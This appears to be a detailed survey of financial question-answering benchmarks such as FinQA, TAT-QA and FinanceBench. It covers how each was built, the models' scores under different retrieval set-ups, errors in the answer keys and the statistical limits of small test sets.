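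Only 42% of TAT-QA's questions need arithmetic. More than half require copying one or more phrases or figures from the excerpt, and a few require counting. TAT-QA's main addition to FinQA is the handling of units. One question, on an excerpt from Microsoft's accounts, is what share of 2019 revenue came from the commercial cloud business. The text gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion, while the table gives total revenue as 125,843 under the heading "in millions". The answer is 30.28%, but a model that ignores the units will be out by a factor of a thousand. A numerical answer with the right digits but the wrong scale, such as 42.8 million for 42.8 billion, scores zero, as does one with the wrong sign.

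Human annotators scored an F1 of 90.8 on a sample from the test set, and the best model scored 58.0. Of 100 errors by that model that Zhu and colleagues examined, 84 came from choosing the wrong evidence or missing some of it. Nine were wrong calculations and three were wrong units.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) built *ConvFinQA* by turning FinQA's programs into 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions, in which later questions can depend on earlier ones. They split each program into single steps, inserted extra turns that simply ask for a number, and paid finance experts to phrase every turn as a natural question. About 30% of the conversations join two FinQA questions about the same report.

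One conversation asks for a company's share-based compensation cost in 2010 (probably $18.1 million), the related tax benefit (−$6.3 million), and then their sum, 11.8. The next question is "and what was that sum in 2009?", and the model must work out that "that sum" means 14.6 − 5.2 = 9.4. The last question asks for the change between the two sums, 2.4. More than 60% of the questions depend on earlier ones in this way. Real follow-up questions also depend on the answers, since an analyst who finds a surprising number will probably abandon the planned questions and investigate it. A conversation that follows a program written in advance can't include such changes.

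Experts answered 89.4% of a sample of ConvFinQA questions correctly, and crowd workers 46.9%. FinQANet, trained on the data, scored 68.9%. OpenAI's GPT-3, given a few solved examples and the right evidence, averaged about 45% at best, close to the 43% that BloombergGPT scored about five months later. The two models' scores are not quite comparable, because ConvFinQA's test answers had not been released and Wu and colleagues tested BloombergGPT on the development set. GPT-3 was better at calculating than at looking numbers up. Asked for "that value in the subsequent year", it often gave the earlier year's value again.

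### Nested tables and answers as code

*MultiHiertt* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) covers the tables that FinQA left out. It has 10,440 questions, about a fifth of them from FinQA, on documents that average nearly four tables and 1,646 words. Most of the tables have headings within headings. One question is how much sales grew in 2018 in the segment with the most funding in 2017. The second table shows that this was Aerospace Systems, with 9,560 against 9,277 for the next segment. In the first table, its product sales rose from 10,064 to 11,087 and its service sales fell from 2,067 to 2,009, so the answer is 1,023 − 58 = 965. A model that looks only for "Product" and "2018" will find 2,894, which belongs to another segment.

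The best model got 36.2% of the answers exactly right, while two professionals who each answered 60 questions averaged 83.1%. On questions that needed the text and at least two tables, the model's score dropped to 21.0%.

BizBench, a 2023 test of quantitative reasoning in business and finance, changed the form of the answer. Its makers rewrote FinQA's programs as Python, an ordinary programming language, because a line such as divide(9413, 20.01) doesn't tell a reader what is being divided. In that style the Garmin answer might read:

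```python
vested_value_2006 = 9413
vested_value_2005 = 8249
option_value_2006 = 20.01
option_value_2005 = 9.48
shares_2006 = vested_value_2006 / option_value_2006
shares_2005 = vested_value_2005 / option_value_2005
answer = shares_2006 - shares_2005
```

Code is easier to audit than FinQA's notation and is not limited to ten operations. It also prevents most arithmetic errors. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026) sorted the errors that two systems made on FinQA's test questions. A basic system made 208 arithmetic errors, while the paper's full system, which writes Python and checks its own answers, made 25. Running a program does not reveal that a number came from the wrong cell, and errors on questions that draw on several tables barely changed, from 76 to 77.

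### Scores since the first tests

*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) collects the early FinQA results for general models. GPT-3 scored 14.4% when it answered directly and 26.1% when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 48.6%, and GPT-4 scored 69.4% when it wrote code. The table below compares the human and launch scores with results from 2026.

| Test (measure) | Human experts | Best model at launch | 2026 result |
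|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (execution accuracy) | 91.2 | 61.2 | 78.3, Abdallah and colleagues |
| TAT-QA (F1) | 90.8 | 58.0 | 78.1, Shu and colleagues |
| ConvFinQA (accuracy per question) | 89.4 | 68.9 | 81.9, Shu and colleagues |
| MultiHiertt (exact match) | 83.1 | 36.2 | 71.2, Abdallah and colleagues |

The 2026 results for FinQA and MultiHiertt come from *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026), which uses several copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model of modest size. Some copies bet for or against each fact, formula, unit and sign, and another then writes code from the claims that survive. The MultiHiertt figure is for the development set, not the test set. On TAT-QA, *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) reports a method that scored about 80 to 83, beating earlier systems, though on a filtered subset of the questions.

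FinQA scores have hardly moved since 2023, when Li and colleagues got a score of 78 from GPT-4 by having it write out its reasoning. This is partly because the 2026 studies used small open models or older ones such as GPT-4o rather than the strongest available, so the table probably understates what current models can do. Errors in the reference answers may also limit scores. Even the human experts disagreed with the references about one time in eleven.

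Some published scores are odd enough to suggest that they depend as much on the scoring method as on the models' reasoning. The comparison table in Abdallah and colleagues' study, which draws on other researchers' results, gives GPT-4o 72.5% on FinQA and o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed for long reasoning, 49.1%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scores eight points lower than its ordinary model V3. Mismatches in rounding, percentages or answer format seem likelier to explain o1-preview's low score than much weaker arithmetic, although the table alone can't settle it.

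### What the excerpt takes out of the task

In FinQA the model reads about 690 words and numbers, including a table of about six rows. Someone has already found the company, the right filing and the right page, which is stage 1 of an analyst's work and the slow part of stage 2. The model also doesn't have to check whether the excerpt contains the answer. It never sees the rest of the filing, where a footnote might change how an analyst would treat the number. For example, any careful reader given the invented Dunmore Pumps' income statement without the note on the factory closure would arrive at the 8% margin.

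Finding the relevant facts can be difficult even within a single page. When Chen and colleagues gave FinQANet exactly the sentences and rows that the experts had marked, its FinQA score rose from 61.2% to 70.0%.

*Show Your Work* (2026), a test of small open models, still supplies excerpts from filings but makes the answer harder to find. Each answerable question comes with the page that holds the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one, in random order. The model must support every answer with a word-for-word quotation. For 125 of the 1,000 questions, the correct response is that the pages do not contain the answer.

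### FinQA's questions in whole filings

Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues (2024) measured the effect directly in *DocFinQA*. They traced 7,621 FinQA questions back to 1,236 complete SEC filings, which average about 123,000 words, some 175 times the length of FinQA's excerpts. *DocFinQA* kept the questions and answers but replaced FinQA's programs with Python code from BizBench. Reddy and colleagues left out questions for which they could not obtain the filing or generate working code.

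Filings of that length did not fit into most models of the time, so the researchers split each one into overlapping passages of about 500 tokens and used a retrieval program to find the relevant ones. The best of the four programs they compared ranked the right passage first about 35% of the time and in the top three about 55%.

GPT-3.5 answered about 67% of FinQA's test questions correctly when given the right excerpt, but only 42.6% of DocFinQA's with the best retrieval. Failed searches can account for the whole drop. If the model had answered 67% of questions correctly when the right passage was among the top three retrieved, and none otherwise, it would have scored about 37%.

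GPT-4 did better, scoring 51.5% with retrieval on a subsample of 400 questions. Reddy and colleagues also tested it without retrieval, and it scored 46.5% on filings of fewer than 100,000 tokens. It had to read longer filings in pieces and summarise the relevant parts before answering, and it scored 23.0% on those.

Those are old models, and many newer ones can take in a whole 10-K at once, but long documents still cause trouble. Abdallah and colleagues' system scored 78.3% on FinQA but 50.7% on a set of harder questions from DocMath-Eval about long documents with several tables. DocMath-Eval also reuses questions from FinQA, TAT-QA and MultiHiertt, according to *Synthetic Data-Driven Prompt Tuning for Financial QA over Tables and Documents* (2025).

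Shu and colleagues' result seems more encouraging. Their system scored 76.8% on FinQA even though it had to search a pool of 52,847 passages for its evidence. But the pool came from the pages that FinQA's questions are about, not from complete filings, so it left out most of the text that could mislead a search. FinQA's experts also wrote their questions with the page in front of them, and many of the questions don't name the company. "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?" makes sense beside one company's tax note, but it could have many correct answers in a pool drawn from hundreds of companies. DocFinQA avoids this problem by telling the model which filing to use.

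In *FinSAgent* (2026), a strong long-context model answered only 64 of 143 FinanceBench questions (44.8%) fully correctly, even when given complete 10-Ks with no retrieval. A system that planned its searches earned a higher average rating for correctness.

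## How was FinanceBench built, and what did its first test find?

FinQA's experts wrote each question from a page that the models also received. FinanceBench questions come without a page, so when one asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022, as is typical, whoever runs the test decides how the model will access Boeing's 10-K. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) argued in *FinanceBench* that earlier test sets, including FinQA, had not tested the work firms were starting to give language models, which was to find the right passage in a long document and then reason about it.

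Five of FinanceBench's six authors worked at Patronus AI, a start-up that sold software for testing language models. They wanted clear-cut questions that any usable system should get right, so a system that does well has met little more than a minimum standard.

### Forty companies and three kinds of question

The full set has 10,231 questions about 40 US-listed companies, 38 of which were in the S&P 500. The companies range in size from Apple, then worth $2.7 trillion, to Foot Locker, worth $1.8 billion. The filings date from 2015 to 2023. The paper puts their total at 361 in one place and 360 in another, and its breakdown by type adds up to 360: 270 10-Ks, 5 annual reports with similar content, 29 8-Ks, 29 earnings releases and 27 10-Qs. The 10-Ks account for 93% of the questions.

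Every question comes with a reference answer, the text that supports it and the page number. Some also have a note on how the annotator reached the answer.

| Type | Who or what produced the questions | Companies | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-relevant | The research team wrote 25 stock questions and put them to each company | 37 | 925 | Did Boeing's gross margin improve in 2022? (Yes, from 4.8% to 5.3%) |
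| Novel | Annotators wrote new questions about one company and one filing | 37 | 1,323 | Leaving out acquisitions and disposals, which segment held back 3M's growth in 2022? (Consumer, down 0.9%) |
| Metrics-generated | A program filled in templates with figures from 10-Ks | 32 | 7,983 | What was Coca-Cola's cost of goods sold as a share of revenue in 2021? (39.7%) |

The team wrote the standard questions with financial analysts and refined them by reading filings and interviewing people in the industry. Some questions don't suit every company, so their wording allows for exceptions. The one about operating margin, for example, asks the model to say so if the measure isn't useful for the company, a hint an analyst wouldn't have. For American Express, the reference answer is that operating margin isn't useful, because a financial services company looks at its net interest margin instead.

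Annotators writing the novel questions were told to ask things an analyst would want to know, to cover different parts of the reports, and to require reasoning as well as copying. But when Islam and colleagues later reviewed a sample, they found that many of these questions needed only extraction. One asks whether the chip maker AMD reported depending heavily on any customer in 2022, and a single sentence in the 10-K gives the answer (one customer made up 16% of revenue).

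### From a base metric to a finished question

The templates produced 78% of the set. Two annotators first went through the income statements, balance sheets and cash flow statements in the companies' 10-Ks for 2015 to 2022 and copied out up to 18 standard figures from each filing. Islam and colleagues call these base metrics. A program then did the rest, as the Coca-Cola question shows:

1. The annotator copies two lines from the 2021 income statement: revenue of $38,655 million and cost of goods sold of $15,357 million.
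2. The program divides one by the other: 15,357 / 38,655 = 0.3973.
3. It puts the company, the year and the name of the ratio into a template, and adds an instruction to use the income statement.
4. It stores 39.7% as the reference answer and the full text of the income statement's page as the evidence.

The same two lines for 2020 are 33,014 and 13,433, which the program could use to calculate a second ratio (40.7%) and revenue growth (17.1%). The two annotators copied a little over 2,300 figures each, which supplied enough data for 7,983 questions. Harder templates combine statements or years. One is for PepsiCo's depreciation and amortization as a percentage of revenue, which requires figures from the cash flow statement and the income statement. Another is for General Mills' cash conversion cycle, roughly the number of days between paying suppliers and collecting from customers, which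 requires three separate ratios.

To vary the questions' wording, the program chose among 22 opening clauses and 14 closing ones. Some are rather playful, such as the instruction in an AMD question to imagine being an equity analyst whose internet connection has failed.

The templates remove several decisions that an analyst would face. They usually name the statement to use, and they give the formula for any ratio with more than one common definition. Annotators recorded a base metric only where a line in a single statement clearly matched it, typically 14 of the 18. Questions about operating income require the "unadjusted" figure that management reported. For the invented Dunmore Pumps, the reference answer would therefore be the 8% margin, which includes the effect of the factory closure. These questions test stages 2 and 4 of an analyst's work (extracting and comparing) but not stage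 3 (adjusting the accounts).

Rounding also reduces precision. The question about Coca-Cola's 2017 return on assets asks for two decimal places, and the reference answer is 0.01. A model that miscalculated the return as 0.6% or 1.4% would still round to the right answer.

Islam and colleagues sorted the 8,908 stock and template questions by the reasoning they require. About 28% need only extraction, 66% need numerical reasoning and 6% need logical reasoning, which covers judgements such as whether a ratio looks healthy. They didn't publish a split for the novel questions. Since templates can only produce extractions and calculations, the 518 logical questions presumably all belong to the set built from the 25 stock questions, and would make up more than half of it.

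### The annotators and the checks

The team recruited 20 annotators with education and experience in finance, many of them treasury analysts, junior analysts or people with finance MBAs. Each took a short screening test and spoke with the researchers. Five left early because their work was poor, and the team discarded it. Of the other 15, two copied the base metrics and 13 contributed between 19 and 369 stock and novel questions each.

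Each week a senior analyst checked about 20 to 25 items per annotator, or 10–20% of what they had produced, and sent back corrections. Near the end the team kept only four annotators who had proved reliable. It then reviewed about 10% of the stock and novel questions again and fixed the errors it found. This is more supervision than many test sets get, but most of the questions probably never had a second reader. Islam and colleagues also published no human score for comparison, whereas FinQA has one.

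### The open sample of 150

Nearly everything known about how models perform on FinanceBench comes from 150 of its questions. Patronus AI (2023) published these for noncommercial use and offers the full set under licence. The sample has 50 questions of each type, and every standard question appears twice. The 150 questions draw on 84 filings, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), a study of how agents search company document collections.

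Splitting the sample equally among the three question types makes it varied, but quite different from the full set. Template questions fall from 78% of the full set to 33% of the sample, and novel questions rise from 13% to 33%. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) reports that about 75% of the open questions come from 10-Ks, compared with 93% in the full set. A score on the sample therefore doesn't estimate the score on all 10,231 questions. With only 150 questions, the score also has a margin of error of six or seven points either way for a model that gets about 80% right.

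### Five ways of supplying the filings

In November 2023, Islam and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and its newer version GPT-4-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2, and Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to run. They used five set-ups but did not test every model in all of them.

- Closed book: the model gets only the question.
- Shared store: the model gets passages retrieved from one database of all 360 filings. The database is a vector store, which represents each passage as a list of numbers (an embedding) so that the program can find the passages closest in meaning to the question.
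- Single store: the search works the same way, but each filing has its own database, so passages can come only from the right filing.
- Long context: the model gets the whole filing in its prompt.
- Oracle: the model gets only the evidence pages or, for template questions, the financial statements it needs.

Only the shared store requires the system to find the right filing, which is part of stage 1 of an analyst's work. The single-store and long-context set-ups supply the filing, and the oracle setting supplies the right page. Islam and colleagues regarded the closed-book and oracle settings as artificial reference points.

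In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens and Claude 2 could take in 100,000. The filings behind the open questions average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG*. For long-context testing, Islam and colleagues had to cut the longest filings to their first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens. They justified this by saying that nearly all the questions concern the earlier parts of the documents.

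Members of the research team graded all 2,400 answers by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. They were fairly lenient and could accept an answer in billions where the question asked for millions, a small rounding error, or a different but defensible answer to a question of judgement. But they marked a right answer as incorrect if its reasoning contradicted the evidence. A response counted as a failure to answer when the model explicitly said it lacked the information.

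### The 2023 results

The main results cover eight combinations of model and set-up, each with 150 questions.

| Set-up | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | GPT-4-Turbo | 14 | 5 | 131 | 9% |
| Shared store | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 | 19% |
| Shared store | GPT-4-Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 | 19% |
| Single store | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 | 41% |
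| Single store | GPT-4-Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 | 50% |
| Long context | Claude 2 | 114 | 32 | 4 | 76% |
| Long context | GPT-4-Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 | 79% |
| Oracle | GPT-4-Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 | 85% |

The paper lists 126 failures to answer in the closed-book row, which is almost certainly a mistake for 131. The row adds up to only 145 with the printed figure, whereas 131 brings it to 150 and makes the column match its printed total of 324. Plain GPT-4, whose results appear only in an appendix, did worse overall than GPT-4-Turbo.

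GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 9% to 85% as the set-up did more of the searching for it. Even with the right pages in the prompt, it got 22 questions wrong. Those errors can't come from the search, so they are the study's best evidence of weak reading or reasoning, though some may also reflect disputable reference answers.

A wrong answer can do more harm than a refusal. An analyst who reads that the model can't find a figure will look it up, but one who gets a plausible wrong figure may put it into a forecast. With the shared store, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 gave the same number of correct answers, but GPT-4-Turbo gave 20 wrong ones and Llama 2 gave 104. When the models did answer, GPT-4-Turbo was right 59% of the time and Llama 2 was right 22% of the time.

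In the other set-ups, GPT-4-Turbo correctly answered 82% of the questions it attempted, both with a separate store for each filing and with the whole filing. It declined 58 questions with the separate stores and 6 with the whole filing. With separate stores, then, poor search mostly left it without an answer and seldom misled it.

Results by question type also suggest that search was the main problem. Models usually did worst on the template questions, although the arithmetic is mostly simple. But with the whole filing in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo did better on them than on either of the other types. Islam and colleagues concluded that retrieving the right information was part of the difficulty. This is probably because income statements look much alike to a search program that compares meanings, and the table may not name the company.

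The team also read the answers for patterns. Some correct answers were more useful than the reference answers because they showed each step and gave both absolute and percentage changes. Some refusals told the user where to find the information but still counted as failures. Islam and colleagues worried most about hallucinations, fluent answers that the filing did not support, some with pages of working.

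### Where the figure of 81% comes from

Patronus AI announced FinanceBench on November 16, 2023 under a headline about state-of-the-art systems that "fail spectacularly". The first result it reported was that GPT-4-Turbo failed 81% of the time with a retrieval system that used the shared store. The table shows that most of these failures were refusals, as the model declined to answer 101 of the 150 questions and answered 20 incorrectly. The 81% figure is correct, but only for that set-up. The same model failed 21% of the time when it had the whole filing, a result the announcement included lower down.

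There was a reasonable case for leading with the shared-store result. Islam and colleagues argued that firms used retrieval because long prompts were slow and expensive, and because the longest filings didn't fit in one. Keeping a separate store for each filing also seemed impractical to them. Anand Kannappan, the chief executive of Patronus AI, told Fortune that a company with 10,000 documents wouldn't keep 10,000 databases (Confino 2023, *A startup tested if ChatGPT and other AI chatbots could understand SEC filings*). But Patronus AI had a product to sell to firms with unreliable systems, and its announcement invited customers to test theirs on its platform.

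The weak point in the argument is that the shared store was very basic. Most questions name a company and a year, which a firm could use to narrow the search without building thousands of databases. *Greenback Bears and Fiscal Hawks* (2024), which introduced embeddings trained on financial text, repeated the shared-store test with a better pipeline. A model rewrote each question before the search, and every passage was labeled with its source file's name, which includes the company and the date. Together with the new embeddings, these changes raised the share of correct answers from 19% to 55%. The embeddings contributed about eight points, so most of the improvement came from fairly simple changes to the questions and passages.

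Press coverage was less accurate than the announcement. Confino's headline said the chatbots failed about 70% of the time and succeeded only when told exactly where to look. The 70% matches the share of questions Llama 2 answered wrongly with the shared store. The second claim is wrong, because GPT-4-Turbo answered 79% correctly with the filing in its prompt, and it still had to find the right page among a hundred or more. The article reports this result correctly further down.

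The 81% failure rate is still cited more than the other results in the table. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that FinanceBench found GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval failed on 81% of questions, and does not mention the other set-ups. Patronus AI gives the same number in its documentation. Neither statement is false, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a measure of how well language models understand filings, when it mostly measures one simple search program from 2023.

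### Question first or filing first

The long-context scores depended heavily on whether the filing or the question came first in the prompt. The main test put the filing first. When Islam and colleagues put the question first, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 78% to 25% and Claude 2's from 76% to 37%. (The 78% is the same result as the 79% in the table, rounded differently.) If they had tried only the question-first order, long prompts would have looked hardly better than the shared store.

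The FinanceBench paper suggests that a model loses track of the question after reading thousands of tokens of filing. The oracle results fit this explanation. In that test the model reads only a few pages, and GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with the question first (89% against 85%), though a gap that small could be chance.

Later models showed the same weakness for at least a while. *LongReason* (2025), a test of reasoning over artificially lengthened texts, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o did well with either order when the text was short, but did much worse with the question first as the text grew. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also did poorly when the question came first. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers current models including Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends putting long documents above the question, but gives no figure for the difference.

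### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

Islam and colleagues listed several limits of the test. Each question stands alone, without the follow-up questions an analyst would ask. Each question also concerns only one company. They attributed this partly to their interviews, in which analysts said they mostly ask about single companies, and partly to the extra difficulty of handling two documents at once. The benchmark therefore tests stage 4 of an analyst's work only in part, since it includes many comparisons across years but none with rivals.

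FinanceBench uses only public documents, whereas analysts in venture capital, for example, work largely from private ones. The companies it covers are mostly large, and their reports are well written and properly audited. A small company with messy accounts might be harder for a model, and analysts might want help most with such companies.

Some of the questions are easy. Islam and colleagues wrote that most models can answer these, often without any documents, and one asks only what industry the packaging company Amcor works in. GPT-4-Turbo's closed-book score of 9% seems inconsistent with that claim, but the model may have been able to answer more questions than it did, because it declined 131 and got 14 of the other 19 right. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) gives a better idea of how hard the questions are. It sorted 141 of the open questions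 by difficulty, leaving out nine with missing documents. Of the 141, 53 ask for a single data point and 47 for a complex calculation. Only nine require a calculation and then a judgement on the result, and two ask for the main factors behind a change.

Some reference answers are also open to dispute because they depend on an analyst's assumptions. One standard question is whether a company is capital-intensive, meaning that it needs a lot of plant and equipment to operate. The reference answer is no for 3M, where fixed assets are 20% of total assets, but yes for CVS Health, where they are only 5.6%. The annotators seem to have given more weight to return on assets, which was high at 3M and low at CVS, but another analyst could reasonably reverse both answers.

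The answer to another standard question, whether a company has positive working capital, can depend on an unstated definition. For the glass maker Corning, the annotator left out cash, counted only operating items such as inventories and unpaid bills, and got $831 million. For American Water Works, a utility, the reference answer is minus $1,561 million, but the calculation recorded beside it counts only operating items and comes to plus $124 million. By the definition used for Corning, the answer would be yes instead of no. The 2023 graders accepted different answers if they were defensible, but an automatic grader that only compares answers with the reference would mark a yes wrong.

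## How far can scores on these question sets be trusted?

Recent scores on FinanceBench's 150 open questions run from 45% to 99%. Models probably don't differ by that much, and a good deal of the spread comes from how each team set up its test.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) published one of the better-documented results in *Bad Genius*. (This Zhu is not the one behind TAT-QA.) They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a plain search harness and a store of 366 filings, so the model had to find the right company and year as well as the right page. It answered every question five times and got 73.2% right (95% confidence interval 66.9% to 79.3%), as graded by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its successors. GPT-4-Turbo got 19% with the shared store in 2023.

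The table sets this beside other results on the same questions. Microsoft's *AgenticRAG* gave its models a more elaborate set of search tools.

| Test | Model | Filings to search | Questions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, plain harness | GPT-5.4 | 366 | 150 | 73.2% |
| *AgenticRAG* | GPT-5-mini | 84 | 150 | 92.0% |
| *AgenticRAG* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 150 | 91.8% |
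| *AgenticRAG*, evidence pages supplied | GPT-5-mini | None | 150 | 94.0% |
| *FinSAgent*, whole 10-Ks supplied | A long-context model | None | 143 | 44.8% |

Going by the table, GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, beats GPT-5.4 by 19 points. The set-ups explain that better than the models do.

*AgenticRAG* searched only the 84 filings that the open questions cite. These come from 32 companies, so a search for Boeing's 2022 10-K has to rule out perhaps two other Boeing filings. In a store of 366 filings, it might have to rule out eight, most of them laid out identically. Some systems don't have to find the right filing at all. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Sarin, Singh and Mehta, 2026) describes a BlackRock system that turns filings into a network of linked facts and, for each FinanceBench question, searches only the facts from the right document.

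The harness affects scores even more. The *AgenticRAG* agent can search the store, look for a phrase inside one document, open up to 1,800 lines at a time and condense its notes when they grow too long. It used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. The same study lists 24.24% for one-pass retrieval and 32.71% for an agent with only keyword-search tools. The 24.24% can't be a score on 150 questions marked once, since 36 right answers give 24.0% and 37 give 24.7%, so that baseline probably covered a different number of questions.

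Leaving out questions can also inflate scores. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* left out nine, and its best system got 82% of the other 141 right. Counting the nine as wrong would lower that to 77%. The software company VectifyAI says that competitors tested on only two-thirds of the questions, and reports 98.7% on all 150 for its own system, Mafin 2.5. That is 148 right answers, seven more than GPT-5-mini got with the evidence pages in its prompt. The score is surprising because some of the reference answers are disputable, and VectifyAI itself warns that they may contain errors. Lenient grading could explain it, as could tuning the system to these particular questions.

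### How much 150 questions can settle

Even a perfectly run test on 150 questions gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a system gets 118 right, as GPT-4-Turbo did in 2023 with the whole filing in its prompt. Its share correct is p = 118/150 = 0.787. Another 150 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score, and Wilson's formula gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result:

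(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 150, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is (0.787 + 0.013 ± 0.067) / 1.026, or about 71% to 84%. The formula treats the questions as independent, but a system can miss several at once if software garbles one filing's tables, so the true range is probably a little wider.

The margin of error shrinks slowly as questions are added. For a score of 80%, it is 3.5 points either way on *FinRetrieval* (2026), a 500-question test in which agents look up financial figures. With 150 questions it is 6.4 points, and for one of FinanceBench's three question types, with 50 questions each, it is about 11. Repeating the same questions doesn't help much, because it averages out the model's inconsistency but not the luck of which questions are in the set. Zhu and colleagues collected 750 answers from GPT-5.4 and still had an interval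 12 points wide.

Two scores near 80% from separate studies have to differ by about nine points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparisons within a study are more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for both systems. In *Bad Genius*, the plain harness and a version tuned on a different benchmark both scored 73.2% on the 150 questions. The interval for the difference between them ran from −3.3 to 3.1 points, about half as wide as the interval for either score.

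### A harness that fitted its thirty questions

The same study gives an example of using a small set of questions both to improve a system and to measure it. One method it tested, Meta-Harness, has a coding agent rewrite the harness repeatedly, guided by the scores and logs of earlier attempts. The agent produced nine candidate harnesses, and the method kept the one that did best on 30 FinanceBench questions, with three attempts at each. That harness got 76 of 90 attempts right (84.4%), against 73 (81.1%) for the untuned harness.

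Zhu and colleagues then tested both harnesses on 45 unseen questions, running each question five times per harness. The untuned harness scored 76.9% and the tuned one 67.1%. The interval for the difference, 2.7 to 16.9 points, excludes zero. The tuned harness scored 16 points lower on the template questions and 13 points lower on the novel ones, but no lower on the stock questions.

Three extra right answers in 90 could easily be chance, and the best of nine candidates is usually ahead partly by luck. The agent may also have written rules that helped on the 30 questions but hurt on others. The other tuning methods in the study, which had more safeguards, did no harm overall but gained almost nothing. The best of them beat the untuned harness by 1.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

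### Finding the page and using it

A single score doesn't show whether a system failed to find the evidence or misread it. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* separates these failures on the open questions. It split the filings into passages of 1,024 tokens, had each search method return five, and measured how often these came from the right filing and what share of the annotated evidence pages they covered. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, also wrote answers to the 50 template questions.

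| Set-up | Right filing found | Evidence pages found | Template answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain embedding search | 88% | 34% | – |
| Same, with rewritten queries and re-ranked results | 93% | 46% | 12% |
| Page-ranking model trained on FinanceBench | 95% | 55% | 30% |
| Search within the right filing only | 100% | 60% | 26% |
| Search within the right pages only | 100% | 100% | 34% |

The searches usually found the right filing, but even a search confined to that filing missed 40% of the evidence pages. This is consistent with the layout of a 10-K, where the same line items appear in the summary, the statements, the notes and the discussion.

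The last row tests only reading and arithmetic. Given only the right pages to search, the small model answered just a third of the template questions correctly, although most of them need only one or two figures and a division. The scoring rule was fairly lenient, accepting an answer if any number in it fell within 3% of a number in the reference answer, with an extra allowance of 0.03. For Coca-Cola's return on assets, where the reference answer is 0.01, an answer of 0.04 would have passed.

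A stronger model makes far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5-mini got 94% of all 150 questions right when *AgenticRAG* gave it the evidence pages and 92% when it had to search, so with a good harness and a small store, searching lowered the score by only two points. GPT-5.4's 73.2% can't be split this way because Zhu and colleagues reported no run with the pages supplied. Most of its errors may come from searching the larger store, but a stricter judge could account for some of them.

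The page-ranking model has a weakness like that of the tuned harness. Its developers trained it on FinanceBench's questions and tested it only on filings it hadn't seen. On the template questions it found 81% of the evidence pages, against 68% for a search confined to the right filing. But on earnings releases it found only 10%, against 36% for the best ordinary method. It had probably learned where financial statements appear in 10-Ks, which helps on FinanceBench because the benchmark consists mostly of 10-Ks.

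### Errors in the answer keys

Some apparent model errors come from the answer key. Tesseract Academy's *Open research, July 2026* (2026) checked FinanceBench's reference answers directly and found a mismatch by a factor of exactly 100 in 15 of 51 numeric cases. Most of these are probably differences of notation, such as 0.397 versus 39.7%, and not wrong figures. A human grader would hardly notice them, but a program that compares numbers would mark a right answer wrong. These mismatches, together with the disputable answers on capital intensity and working capital, suggest that FinanceBench's key is usable if graders don't require an exact match.

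In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) examined four older sets more thoroughly, reviewing 1,330 questions. The sets were CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, which are BizBench's versions of FinQA and TAT-QA; FinCode, also from BizBench; and FinanceMath, which tests the use of financial formulas. Eight graduate students reviewed the questions, and two Chartered Financial Analysts settled disagreements. The team corrected 95 answers and reworded 113 questions that were ambiguous or impossible to solve as written. One question, for example, asked for "the range of" some figures, which could mean 70.18–81.05 or the difference, 10.87.

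Tang and colleagues then compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the ordinary V3 and the reasoning model R1, under the old and new versions.

| Set | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions reworded | V3, old → new | R1, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 | 58 | 61.8 → 85.4 | 60.9 → 87.4 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 | 9 | 89.2 → 91.7 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 | 1 | 80.9 → 87.7 | 83.0 → 95.7 |
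| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 | 45 | 58.5 → 59.5 | 71.0 → 83.5 |

Every score rose, although the new grading was stricter. It allowed an error of 0.2%, where BizBench had allowed 1%, and it checked units and signs, which FinanceMath had ignored. Scores on CodeFinQA rose by 24 and 27 points, but the reviewers had changed only 14% of the questions, so corrections alone can't explain the gains. The rest presumably came from the new version stating the required unit, percentage format and number of decimals. A good part of what the old version measured, then, was whether a model guessed the format. That may be another reason why published FinQA scores have hardly moved since 2023.

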